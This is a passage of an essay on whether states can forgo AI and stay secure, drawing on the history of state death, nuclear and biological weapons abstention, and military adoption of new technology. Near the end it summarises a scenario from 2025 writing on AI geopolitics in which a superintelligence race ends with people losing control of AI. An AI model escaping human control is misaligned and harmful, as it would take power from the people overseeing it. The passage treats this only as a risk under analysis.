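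By then he had bought large numbers of modern rifles and some artillery. France and Russia helped arm him because they wanted to limit Italian and British influence, and Italy itself had supplied rifles while it hoped to make him a client. At Adwa on 1 March 1896, about 100,000 Ethiopians defeated an Italian force of about 17,000. Italy recognized Ethiopia's independence that October.

Ethiopia adopted modern technology selectively. It made few of its own weapons and had hardly any modern industry, but its soldiers had roughly the same kind of rifle as the Italians and far outnumbered them. The Italians also had to supply their army over long mountain tracks, and they were unlucky or badly led. Their brigades marched at night with poor maps, lost contact with one another, and fought the Ethiopians separately. Italy might have avoided the battle if its generals had waited, because Menelik's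 army was running short of food.

The victory kept Ethiopia independent for forty years. When Italy invaded again in October 1935, it had tanks, hundreds of aircraft and mustard gas, while Ethiopia had only a handful of usable planes. Britain and France had stopped arms exports to both countries that summer, which hurt Ethiopia far more because Italy made its own weapons. The League of Nations, which Ethiopia had joined in 1923, imposed economic sanctions on Italy but left out oil. Italian troops entered Addis Ababa in May 1936.

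Ethiopian resistance continued throughout the occupation, but Ethiopia regained independence only after Italy entered the Second World War against Britain. British and Ethiopian forces restored Emperor Haile Selassie in 1941. Fazal writes that about half of the states that died violently after 1816 later returned, and that nationalist resistance is an important predictor of return. Ethiopia had that resistance, and it was also fortunate that Italy went to war with a stronger power.

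Ethiopia's history shows the risk of selective adoption. Buying rifles was enough when rifles were the main weapon, but by the 1930s the country needed aircraft, trained pilots and an industry to support them, and it could not buy all of that in a few months.

### Korea

Korea, which Japan had forced open in 1876, was in the worst position of the three. China and Japan competed for influence there, and after Japan defeated China in 1895, Russia replaced China as Japan's rival. The Korean king lived in the Russian legation for a year after Japanese agents and their accomplices murdered the queen.

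Korea tried to modernize. Between 1897 and 1904 it surveyed land, reorganized its army and introduced electric trams in Seoul. But the army had fewer than 20,000 men, and the government was short of money. Korea declared itself neutral in January 1904, as Russia and Japan approached war, but Japanese troops landed the next month.

Russia and Japan had negotiated over dividing their interests in Korea and neighbouring Manchuria, but unlike Britain and France over Siam, they failed to agree. Korea mattered more to Japan than Siam did to Britain, because it lay close to the Japanese coast and on the route to the mainland. Once Japan had beaten China and Russia, no other power had a reason to resist it in Korea. Britain and the United States accepted Japanese control, although the United States had promised in an 1882 treaty to use its "good offices" if another power treated Korea unjustly.

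In November 1905 Japan took over Korea's foreign relations. By Fazal's definition, the Korean state died then, five years before the annexation. Geography was the largest cause. Late and limited reform made conquest easier, but even a Korean army several times as large would have had to face the Japanese army that defeated Russia. Korea was unlucky in that it might have survived longer if Russia had won or the war had ended in a draw.

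### What may have protected weak states since 1945

Fazal attributes much of the decline in state death to the norm against conquest, a shared standard that states should not take one another's territory by force. Governments wrote it into the League of Nations' founding treaty in 1919 and then into the United Nations Charter. The United States, which came out of the Second World War far stronger than its allies, helped enforce it. Newly independent states in Africa and the Arab world made similar commitments. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition drove it out.

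The norm against conquest protects a state's territory better than its self-government. The Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956 and installed a friendly government, and Vietnam did the same in Cambodia in 1978, but neither annexed the country. Fazal counts some occupations as violent state deaths even without annexation, including the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq. In January 2026, American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas and flew him to New York for trial. A weak state may therefore be fairly safe from annexation but have little protection from coercion.

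At about the same time, nuclear weapons made great powers wary of any invasion that could draw in another nuclear state, and the United States promised to defend many weaker countries, in some cases with nuclear weapons. The data don't clearly show how much alliances help. Fazal found that they had no clear effect on violent state death, but states in danger have the most reason to seek allies. Even if alliances did protect them, allied states might still die about as often as states that were safe to begin with.

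Conquest also became less profitable. A country can now buy most of what it needs from abroad, and few occupiers achieve their long-term political aims. This is probably true on average, but the political scientist Peter Liberman argued in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that a ruthless conqueror can extract a lot from an industrial economy, as Germany did from occupied Western Europe. Much of an occupation's cost comes from finding and suppressing resisters. If AI made surveillance much cheaper, conquest could be profitable more often, and resisters in a state that had declined AI would have fewer ways to hide.

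These changes all came within a few years of one another, so a hazard ratio for the whole period after 1945 cannot separate their effects. Which one mattered most is important to a state that plans to rely on them, because a norm depends on powerful states continuing to support it, while a weaker state can partly control how difficult it is to occupy.

### Small seizures and recent wars

Fazal counts only the deaths of whole states, so a state that lost only a province is not included. Altman (2020) collected new data for *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* and found that attempts to take parts of states had remained far more common than earlier work suggested. Before 1945, a conqueror often started a war and then occupied a large area. Since then, states have more often used a fait accompli, seizing a small area quickly and hoping that the owner will not fight to get it back.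 They have increasingly chosen places with few inhabitants and no garrison.

Altman concludes that states are avoiding war more than they are respecting borders. If the norm of respecting borders were the main restraint, small seizures should have declined along with large conquests. The norm may have made large conquests harder to justify, but fear of big wars would produce the same pattern. Altman later extended the data to 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024 for a book, *Taking Territory*. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), the book traces many of the wars since 1945 to seizures whose planners misjudged how the other side would react.

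The land is often worth little. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that its economic value and ethnic ties do little to explain these seizures, and that the people behind them often want to be seen taking it. Altman and Lee suspect that military officers seeking promotion are frequently responsible. This makes a small garrison on a remote island or border post unusually worthwhile for a state that has fallen behind, because an invader would have to shoot at someone to take the place, even if the garrison could not win.

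Douglas Lemke raises a different objection in a 2025 chapter, *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States*. Lemke looked only at the developing world and included what he calls territorial contenders, groups that govern territory much as states do but lack international recognition. He found that state death became less likely after 1945 for the contenders, but he could not reproduce the decline among recognized states.

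This is the opposite of what the norm should produce, since it is supposed to protect recognized states. Much of the fall in state death may therefore have come from the developed world, where the Second World War destroyed many states and the great powers then remained at peace. But relatively few countries in the developing world were recognized before 1945, so there were few earlier deaths to measure a decline against. Lemke's result weakens the case that the norm protects poor states, but it does not show that they are in as much danger as before.

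Russia has tested the norm against conquest most directly. It annexed Crimea in 2014, and in 2022 it invaded the rest of Ukraine, apparently to control the whole country. In the E-International Relations interview *Tanisha Fazal* (2014), Fazal had already described Ukraine as something like a buffer between Russia and NATO. Russia failed to take Kyiv, and many governments sent Ukraine weapons and imposed sanctions on Russia. They had sent armies to free Kuwait, but they did not send them to Ukraine, partly because Russia's nuclear weapons deterred them.

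Fazal later became more pessimistic. *Conquests Are Back* (2025) describes the norm as crumbling and warns that other powers may be tempted to seize territory if Russia keeps Ukrainian land, especially if other governments recognize the transfer. In 2022 she had argued that accepting a limited violation might do more harm in the long run than rejecting a major one. Her prediction is less certain given Altman's evidence that the world had accepted limited violations for decades without a return to large-scale conquest.

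### The states missing from the list

The historical evidence has a large gap. Fazal's 2004 study used the Correlates of War list of states. To be listed before 1920, a state needed more than 500,000 people and diplomatic missions from both Britain and France, according to Correlates of War's *State System Membership (v2024)*. Those two countries were colonizing much of the world. A kingdom that either of them conquered without first sending a diplomat therefore does not count as a state that died.

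Griffiths and Butcher (2013), in *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816-2011*, criticize both requirements and compile a wider list. It has 134 states in 1816, while the standard Correlates of War list has 23. The number of states on the wider list fell steeply in the mid-nineteenth century and reached its lowest point in 1912. South and Southeast Asia lost states steadily. Some of the lost states joined larger ones without being conquered, but the standard list omits most lost states, however they ended.

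The omission could hide the effect of military weakness on a state's survival. Suppose there are 50 well-armed states and 50 poorly armed ones, and conquerors destroy 5 of the well-armed states and 30 of the poorly armed ones. If diplomats visit all the well-armed states but only 20 of the poorly armed ones, and 2 of those 20 are destroyed, the recorded death rate is 10% in both groups, even though the true rate among the poorly armed states is 60%.

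Ethiopia kept its independence, and European governments sent permanent diplomats once it had proved hard to conquer. The Correlates of War list of states therefore includes it only from 1898, two years after its victory at Adwa. Recognition was partly a reward for military strength, but it may itself have given some protection. Fazal notes that Britain signed treaties with Indian states such as Punjab and Sindh but never set up diplomatic missions there, and that this slight often came before an invasion.

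In *State Membership in the International System*, Fazal describes searching British and French archives for treaties with states that the standard list had left out. Her 2007 book uses the resulting list, which adds many of the missing states. But a state still needed a treaty with a European power to qualify, so the list still omits those that Europeans conquered without one.

Many of the omitted states were badly outmatched. At Omdurman in 1898, a British and Egyptian army with machine guns and modern artillery killed about 10,000 soldiers of the Mahdist state, which had ruled Sudan since 1885, and lost fewer than 50 of its own. But better weapons did not always save a state. Samori Touré, who ruled an empire in West Africa, bought repeating rifles and had his smiths copy them. He fought France on and off for sixteen years before French troops captured him in 1898. Unlike Menelik, he faced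 an enemy that kept attacking, and no rival of France was willing to arm him on a large scale.

A recent case is Nagorno-Karabakh, which Armenians had governed for about three decades without recognition from any UN member. In 2020 Azerbaijan used Turkish and Israeli drones to destroy much of the Armenian side's armour and artillery, and retook a large part of the territory it had lost in the 1990s. It took the rest in about a day in September 2023, and nearly all the Armenian inhabitants fled. The land lay inside Azerbaijan's recognized borders, so the norm against conquest did not apply.

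Nearly every government that might decline AI today has international recognition, which Nagorno-Karabakh lacked. Taiwan, which only about a dozen states recognize, is the main exception among advanced economies. For the others, the record since 1945 is a better guide than the colonial conquests, as long as powerful states still treat recognition as a reason not to conquer a country.

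## When states have declined a powerful weapon and stayed secure

Sweden, West Germany and Japan could each have built nuclear weapons during the Cold War. All three decided against it, remained independent and became rich. Unlike Siam and Korea, which could not have matched the great powers whatever they decided, these three turned down a weapon within their reach, so they abstained in the strict sense. They are the best evidence that a state can refuse a powerful technology while its rivals have it.

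### Technologies that states left alone

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists technologies that arrived late or never, although many people at the time thought them inevitable. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. By Maas's count, governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

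Maas calls these candidate cases and includes long delays as well as deliberate cancellations, whatever the cause, so the list is long but uneven. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for five thousand years before 1733, but only because nobody had thought of it. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars in the United States partly to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but the short range of their batteries seems a simpler explanation. Teller's bomb would have been very hard to deliver, and smaller bombs could already destroy any target. Critics can fairly object that giving up many of these technologies took little restraint, because they were immature or not worth the money.

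Maas replies that people exaggerate this in hindsight. Cancelled projects leave few traces, and people later assume that a weapon nobody built could never have worked. He accepts that cost or doubts about feasibility ended some projects, but finds that treaty commitments, public pressure or fear of the risks ended others. He may well be right that historians overlook many refusals, but that doesn't show which of the known cases were real refusals.

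AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could expect substantial value from a technology but gave it up because of harm it might do to others. That test is stricter than necessary here, since a government that refuses a weapon out of self-interest still shows that refusal is possible. A case is relevant if the weapon worked and the state could have had it. Nuclear and biological weapons clearly meet that standard.

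### Sweden's long postponement

Swedish military leaders asked for a study of nuclear weapons within weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019) describes how Sweden then designed its civilian nuclear programme so that the reactors could also supply plutonium for weapons. By 1958 its scientists were confident they could build a bomb. The defence research agency had planned for 100 tactical weapons, which supporters in the army wanted mainly to use against an invasion.

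Prime Minister Tage Erlander at first favoured a Swedish bomb, but his Social Democratic Party was divided and he kept postponing the decision. In 1958 parliament funded "protection research", officially a study of how to defend Sweden against nuclear attack, but scientists used it to keep studying weapons design. The delay gave opponents time to organize. Support for a Swedish bomb fell from 40% in 1957 to 17% in 1965, while opposition rose from 36% to 69%.

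The armed forces lost interest too. The army and navy expected the air force to take most of the money for nuclear weapons, and the air force feared having to give up a new fighter aircraft. Sweden was therefore choosing between nuclear weapons and other means of defence.

American policy made it easier for Sweden to decline nuclear weapons. Sweden had chosen reactors that used heavy water and natural uranium, which meant it didn't need foreign fuel. The United States then cut the price of enriched uranium, the fuel for light-water reactors, and required buyers to promise not to use it for bombs. Sweden switched to light-water reactors, whose waste is harder to turn into weapons, because the American fuel was cheaper. Sweden also wanted American missiles, and by 1960 the United States firmly opposed a Swedish bomb.

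Swedish officers came to believe that American nuclear weapons protected their country too. A US policy document of 1960 provided for helping Sweden against a Soviet attack, but Jonter found no evidence that Washington ever told the Swedish government about this. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968. All but five of the treaty's members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

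When Sweden gave up the bomb, it was still some years from being able to build one, because it lacked a plant for extracting plutonium and a secure supply of heavy water. It stayed outside military alliances until 2024, when it joined NATO in response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

### What American protection did in West Germany and Japan

West Germany and Japan, both formal allies of the United States, did not build nuclear weapons. The usual explanation is that a state under another's nuclear protection doesn't need its own bomb. The political scientist Gerzhoy argues in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* that protection was not enough, because a protected state can never be sure that its protector will stay and so wants the bomb as insurance. In his view, West Germany gave up its nuclear ambitions because the United States threatened to withdraw its protection otherwise and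 promised to maintain it if West Germany complied.

Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, finds this convincing and cites Gerzhoy's count that 12 of 27 American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Some of them, including West Germany, hosted large numbers of American troops and nuclear weapons. But Miller asks why such states would start a programme if they expected the United States to make them stop. He answers that the United States had no reputation for enforcing restraint until the 1970s.

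Lanoszka (2018) doubts in *Atomic Assurance* that American threats were decisive. Several conservative politicians in West Germany's coalition government opposed the NPT, and one called it "a Versailles of cosmic dimension". In October 1969 the Social Democrat Willy Brandt became chancellor at the head of a new coalition. He wanted better relations with the Soviet bloc, which regarded the treaty as a test of West German intentions. West Germany signed on 28 November, when the Nixon administration was putting little pressure on it.

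The timing supports Lanoszka, but Gerzhoy's argument explains why West Germany had so few alternatives. Brandt warned that nobody would defend the country if it stayed outside the treaty, and he did not need a specific American threat to reach that conclusion. West Germany also won concessions, including inspections by Europe's own atomic agency and a term of 25 years instead of an unlimited one. Its complaint that the treaty favoured the existing nuclear powers could come up again over AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Boudreaux's argument that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

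Japan left itself more able to build nuclear weapons later. China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964, and a few years later the United States began to withdraw from Vietnam, which made Japanese leaders less sure of American protection. They did not start a weapons programme, but they developed the technology to enrich uranium and extract plutonium from used fuel. This technology also had a civilian purpose, because Japan needed energy. Lanoszka calls the strategy nuclear hedging.

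Japanese critics of the NPT pointed out that it would bind Japan for decades, while the United States could end the alliance with a year's notice. Before parliament ratified the treaty in 1976, the government got the United States to renew its promise to defend Japan against nuclear or conventional attack. It also secured inspection terms similar to those for European countries. In 1977 the United States objected to a Japanese plant for extracting plutonium. It had a legal right to block the work, but accepted a two-year trial. Japan therefore refused the bomb but kept the ability to build one if American protection failed.

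States can reverse these decisions. *German Nuclear Independence From Washington?* (Payne, February 2026) describes a renewed German debate in which a serving general called for German tactical nuclear weapons. One survey found the public evenly split, while others found most Germans opposed. Payne doubts that Germany will leave the NPT under current conditions, but the debate shows that German restraint still depends partly on trust in the United States.

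### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa is the only state to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It completed six bombs of a simple design. NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* estimates their yield at 10 to 18 kilotons each, roughly that of the Hiroshima bomb. Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee that dismantled them, puts the program's cost at less than 680 million rand over ten years, or about $200 million in 1995.

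South Africa's government worried about Cuban troops in Angola, who eventually numbered 50,000, and it could expect little foreign help because of apartheid. In 1978 it adopted a three-stage strategy. At first it would neither confirm nor deny that it had the bomb. If an attack threatened, it would secretly tell powers such as the United States, and if they still did not intervene, it would announce the weapons or test one. The bombs were mainly meant to force an outside power to come to South Africa's defense. The government never went beyond the first stage.

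By the end of the 1980s, Cuba had agreed to withdraw from Angola and the Cold War was ending. President F. W. de Klerk, who took office in 1989, ordered South Africa's nuclear weapons dismantled in February 1990. According to Stumpf, the weapons were no longer needed and made it harder to end the country's isolation. Stumpf's position gave him a reason to present the decision favorably. Some observers suspect that the white government also wanted to keep nuclear weapons from a government led by the African National Congress. In *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb*, Liberman (2001) drew on dozens of interviews with policymakers to weigh security, the interests of the organizations involved and international pressure as rival explanations.

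American pressure had at first made matters worse. In 1976 the United States stopped supplying fuel for a South African research reactor, although the reactor was under IAEA inspection. Stumpf argues that Washington lost what little influence it had as a result. In Sweden, by contrast, the United States gained influence by selling fuel cheaply.

South Africa secretly took its nuclear bombs apart before joining the NPT in July 1991, and told the world about them only in March 1993. Inspectors then had to establish that it had not hidden any material. They compared about twenty years of plant records with the uranium that remained, much of it in more than 270 cylinders of waste that nobody had measured accurately. Stumpf reports that this took 21 months, even though the government let them go almost anywhere. The inspections gave other countries good reason to believe that South Africa had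 disarmed, though they were not what persuaded it to do so.

### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

Ukraine is the usual warning against giving up a powerful weapon. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, more than 4,500 of its nuclear weapons were on Ukrainian soil. Ukraine sent the last of them to Russia in 1996, eighteen years before Russia seized Crimea.

The arsenal Ukraine gave up was less useful than its size suggests. In *The Disintegration of the USSR* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025), a discussion of the historian Mariana Budjeryn's book on the subject, Pifer recounts her finding that Moscow held the authority to launch the missiles. President Leonid Kravchuk asked for a device that would let him block a launch, but his specialists could not make one. In *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* (Arms Control Today, 2022), Budjeryn said that Ukraine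 could have taken control with some effort, but that missiles with ranges of 10,000 kilometres or more were of little use against a neighbour. Ukraine also had no plants to make or replace warheads. NTI's *Risky Business* summarizes her view as being that Ukraine inherited "at most, a nuclear option".

The option may still have been worth something. Retired Russian officers told Pifer, who had helped negotiate the transfer as an American diplomat, that only Ukrainian personnel had guarded the stored warheads. But keeping them would have required large investments while the economy was shrinking, and Ukraine would have lost Western aid and its new partnerships with the United States and NATO. Many Ukrainians had also turned against everything nuclear after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, and parliament had declared in 1990 that the country wanted to be free of nuclear weapons.

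In return Ukraine received reactor fuel from Russia, American money for dismantling missiles, and the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Ukraine had wanted binding guarantees with consequences for any breach, but the only new provision it got was a promise to consult. When the other signatories met in March 2014, as Russian troops were taking over Crimea, the Russian foreign minister was in the same city but did not attend.

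Budjeryn still thinks Ukraine was right to disarm. Nobody can know whether a nuclear-armed Ukraine would have escaped invasion, or whether Russia would have attacked earlier to stop it taking control of the weapons, so the comparison with West Germany is more informative. Lanoszka argues that allies judge a guarantee largely by the troops the protector stations on their soil. American soldiers in West Germany would have been involved in any war there from the start, whereas no signatory had troops committed to Ukraine's defence.

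### Separating the causes

| State | Protection | Outside pressure | Inspection | Cost of the weapons | Domestic politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | American help, assumed but never promised | Strong by 1960 | Followed the decision | High, at the expense of aircraft | Public and ruling party turned against the bomb |
| West Germany | Alliance and American troops | Present, but its effect is disputed | Accepted on European terms | Affordable | A new government wanted better relations with the East |
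| Japan | Alliance and American troops | Light | Accepted on terms like Europe's | Affordable | Parliament divided, strong antinuclear movement |
| South Africa | None, but the threat receded | Strong, at first counterproductive | Confirmed the dismantling | Low | Leaders wanted to end isolation |
| Ukraine | Written assurances only | Strong, from both Russia and the United States | Followed the decision | High, in a shrinking economy | Reaction to Chernobyl and Soviet rule |

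No single cause explains all five decisions. Cost cannot explain them all, because South Africa's weapons were cheap and West Germany and Japan could have afforded their own. Inspection made the promises more believable but does not seem to have been the main motive anywhere. Outside pressure worked best on governments that needed something from the state applying it. Domestic politics helped in every case, although some domestic support is easy to find for any decision afterward.

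A reduced need for the bomb better explains what happened afterwards. Sweden, West Germany and Japan had or expected American help, and South Africa's main foreign threat had receded. Ukraine, which had a dangerous neighbour and no committed protector, was the only one invaded. Five cases cannot prove that protection accounts for the difference. Fazal found that hardly any states have died since 1945, so most abstainers would probably have survived anyway.

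On the three tests, the protected states kept their independence and prospered, but gave up some freedom from coercion in return for protection. The United States used fuel, missiles and troops to influence their decisions. This was easier to accept because American demands were limited.

### Biological weapons and a treaty without inspections

The United States gave up biological weapons unilaterally. President Richard Nixon announced the decision in November 1969, when 25 years of work on them had just begun to produce results, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. Over the next three years the country destroyed its whole stockpile and kept only defensive research.

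One official reason was that the weapons were unpredictable. A disease may spread back to the attacker's own side, and it acts too slowly to stop an advancing army. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* adds that Nixon was under pressure at home and abroad over the use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam. Renouncing germ weapons let him answer that criticism without giving up much, since he allowed the army to go on using tear gas.

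The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 extended the ban to other countries and took effect in 1975, but it did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union, which administered the convention with Britain and the United States, broke it from the start. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* reports that a Soviet programme to make weapons with genetic engineering was under way before the convention took effect. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

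Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed throughout, according to *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases*. By then, a senior Soviet scientist had defected and given Western governments much better information. Despite the admission, Britain and the United States were still challenging Russia in 1993 about continuing work, according to *Nuclear blindness*.

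Inspections would have been difficult, because the same laboratories and fermenters can make vaccines or weapons. In 2001 the United States withdrew its support for a draft inspection system, partly because it thought the system would create false confidence, according to *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat*. Without inspections, the convention had already failed for about twenty years to restrain the Soviet Union, one of its most important members. Yet the Soviet Union never used its secret advantage to defeat or coerce the United States. The United States could safely give up biological weapons because they had limited value and it had other ways to retaliate, not because the treaty protected it. A country without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally could have been in much greater danger.

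### Did Tokugawa Japan give up the gun?

The most famous story of a country that refused a weapon comes from Noel Perrin, an American professor of English. *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) argues that Japan turned away from firearms after using them on a large scale. Portuguese travellers brought guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers. By Perrin's account, from the early seventeenth century the shogunate put gunmaking under central control and cut orders until few gunsmiths were left. He thought the large warrior class disliked a weapon that let a peasant kill a swordsman, and that the sea made the country hard to invade. Perrin hoped the example would encourage people who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons.

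Historians of Japan have objected that there was no general abandonment of guns. The shogunate and the domains kept guns in their armouries, and samurai continued to study gunnery in specialized schools. The historian David Howell has shown that guns were also widespread in villages, where farmers used them to hunt and to scare animals away from crops. The authorities registered and restricted these guns but let many farmers keep them. Maas's description of the episode as a 250-year firearms ban is therefore too strong.

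Japanese guns improved much more slowly than European ones because Japan had no major war between 1638 and the 1850s. Hoffman's model, in which rulers improve weapons by fighting with them, explains this without assuming that Japan decided to refuse guns. The shogunate also faced no strong foreign enemy for most of that time. At most, the case shows that a government can control a weapon at home while no foreign power is using a better one against it.

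### How well AI fits the conditions for refusal

Five conditions recur in cases where states refused a weapon and remained secure, though few cases had all five. These conditions make refusal easier, but a state may manage without one if the others are strong.

Nuclear and germ weapons, which some states have declined, have limited military value. Nuclear weapons are powerful, but a government can hardly use them except to deter an attack on its survival. Germ weapons are hard to aim or control. AI can help with surveillance, logistics, hacking and the control of drones, so an army that refuses it altogether falls behind in many tasks at once. Declining particular uses of AI is more like declining those weapons. For example, an army loses little by keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and it avoids the risk of an AI error.

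*A substitute or a protector.* Sweden bought fighter aircraft instead of building nuclear weapons, and the United States kept its nuclear weapons when it gave up biological ones. Many advanced economies have allies or nuclear weapons that would deter an invader with better AI. These would be less useful against hacking or economic pressure, because nobody is likely to answer those with a nuclear threat. A protector's interests may also differ this time. The United States wanted its allies to do without nuclear weapons, but since 2025 its government has promoted exports of American AI to them. An ally that refused might face pressure to adopt it.

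A state that declines a weapon on its own is safer if it can see a neighbour starting to build one, because it then has time to react. In 1977 satellites apparently spotted South Africa preparing for a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert, and diplomatic pressure made the government abandon the site. Large AI data centres are also visible, but observers can't tell from the outside what they are for, and an army can put a new model into its existing drones without any outward sign. In this respect AI is closer to biological weapons. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden for two decades.

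Sweden and Japan depended on a few countries for nuclear fuel and technology, which helped those suppliers slow the spread of the bomb. A state that declines a weapon benefits when fewer of its neighbours can get it. Similarly, only a handful of companies can make the most advanced AI chips or train a frontier model. But anyone can copy an open-weight model, so a state can't rely on the small number of suppliers to keep capable AI from its neighbours.

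The weapons these states declined had little civilian use, and AI fits this condition worst. A country can have nuclear power without nuclear weapons, and the NPT recognizes a right to do so. Sweden kept its reactors, using fuel that made electricity cheaper and a bomb less practical. South Africa saved money and regained trade by disarming. None of the states that declined nuclear weapons had to give up a technology that their factories, hospitals and offices needed to stay competitive.

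Civilian and military AI overlap so much that a state that refuses a general-purpose model gives up both uses. Maas contrasts AI with some past weapons projects, which required years of spending before they produced anything useful, so a government could stop them without disappointing customers. AI already earns money at each stage of its development, which gives companies and their users a reason to oppose a halt. Sweden's experience is therefore better evidence that a state can refuse particular military uses of AI than that it can refuse AI in its economy.

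## What a state loses by adopting AI late

Japan began its reforms about a century after Britain started to industrialize, and within thirty years it had a modern army and navy. A state that declines AI now and plans to adopt it later is counting on catching up in a similar way. Whether it can depends on how the gap changes while it waits. It would lose some growth and military strength by starting late, but could make up much of both if AI spreads through armies and economies as slowly as electricity did. But if AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, the leaders may advance too fast for any latecomer to catch up.

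### What electricity did for armies

Ding and Dafoe point out that a general-purpose technology such as electricity keeps improving, and that it brings its full benefits only after people have changed the technologies around it. Factories, for example, needed new machine tools, each with its own electric motor, before electricity changed how they worked.

Electrical equipment spread just as gradually through the armed services, taking many decades after the invention of the dynamo in 1866 and the transformer in 1886. Armies and navies used it for communications, fortifications, transport and the control of weapons. It also made their suppliers' factories more productive.

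A weak civilian base can keep a military from making full use of a new technology, as happened in Russia with electricity. In 1904 Russia's military was the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, but the country had too little electrical industry to exploit electricity across its forces as Britain did. Ding and Dafoe calculate that Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930. Yet Russia kept pace with Britain in submarines, so it is harder to blame the electrical gap on poverty or bad leadership, which would have held back submarines too. A navy can buy or copy a submarine, but electrification needed technicians, manufacturers and power stations throughout the country.

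One pair of countries is weak evidence, and Japan's victory over Russia in 1905 complicates it. Japan had also industrialized late, but its navy used wireless to find and follow the Russian fleet before destroying it at Tsushima. A country with a modest electrical industry could evidently master one important application of electricity and use it to win.

Horowitz puts more weight on military organization. The adoption capacity theory in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* holds that an innovation spreads faster when it costs less and requires less change from the military adopting it. An innovation that threatens the status of an elite, such as the fighter pilots in an air force, spreads slowly even when it is cheap. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it was the world's best at using battleships and at first wanted aircraft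 mainly as spotters for them. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as moving airfields and overtook the Royal Navy.

Ding and Dafoe reject the view, which Horowitz takes seriously, that general-purpose technologies spread quickly and so narrow the gaps between armies. Part of the disagreement disappears if equipment spreads faster than organization. An army can get a model or a drone component within months, but it needs years to train people to use it well.

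Ukraine has no frontier AI developer, but its drone makers fit cheap modules that lock onto a target and steer the drone to it after jamming cuts the pilot's link. Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. But only about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine bought in 2024 were AI-enhanced. The modules run small models on commercial chips, so an army could use them without access to frontier AI. Ukraine also had a large software industry before the invasion, and its soldiers deal directly with manufacturers. A state that had kept AI out of its universities and companies would find such modules much harder to improvise. Russia has fielded similar drones, and neither side has won the war with them.

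### What a late adopter can buy

A state that waits ten years and then buys a model gets ten years of progress at once, if somebody will sell it one. But it can't buy officers who know when to distrust the model, companies that can adapt it, or government records the model can use. Even rich countries with open markets develop these resources at different speeds. Ding and Dafoe calculate that the United States had nearly twice as many computers per person as Japan in 2000–05, decades after the first personal computers.

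Japan remained prosperous and secure with half as many computers, so a lag of this kind is not a disaster in itself. But Japan also had an American security guarantee, and no hostile neighbour had computerized much faster.

A cautious government can also keep the foundations while it declines most uses of AI. It can train engineers, pay for research and test foreign models in a few offices without relying on them. Japan hedged in a similar way on nuclear weapons, refusing the bomb but keeping the skills and plants to build one. This approach costs less than full adoption, but engineers tend to leave a country where they cannot practise.

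### How a lead could compound

By contrast, *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* (2025) argues that a state that starts late might never catch up. It assumes that states do not coordinate to prevent dangerous AI development, and that access to AI capabilities "overwhelmingly determines geopolitical outcomes". Under these assumptions, if AI automates the main bottlenecks in AI research and the best AI also produces the fastest improvements, the leader's advantage grows until it becomes a decisive strategic advantage. In this scenario, the superpowers anticipate this and race for superintelligence with heavy state support.

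The race ends in one of three ways. One superpower may win and be able to overpower everybody else. People may lose control of the AI, and humanity then dies out or permanently loses its power over events. Or a superpower may realize that it is losing and start a major war by attacking the leader's programme while it still can. Such a war is likely only if progress is predictable, or if the leader's research is visible enough for the other side to know how far behind it is.

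Middle powers do badly in all three. They cannot win the race, and none can make the superpowers stop on its own. Some might ally with one superpower and hope that it wins, a strategy the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". The patron would have to build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a devastating war. If each of these had an independent 50% chance, the wager's chance of success would be one in eight. Even if the wager succeeded, the middle power could not resist coercion by its patron. It might be rich, but it would survive as a state only as long as the patron allowed.

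*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes such a victory as a move from anarchy to hierarchy in international relations. Waltz's theory would then no longer apply, because states would have an authority above them, though not one they had chosen.

### The assumption that carries the conclusion

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that better AI improves at a faster percentage rate, with nothing to offset this. It isn't enough for AI to help with research. Suppose that a country's AI capability *C* grows according to

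d*C*/d*t* = *aC*<sup>1+*k*</sup>,

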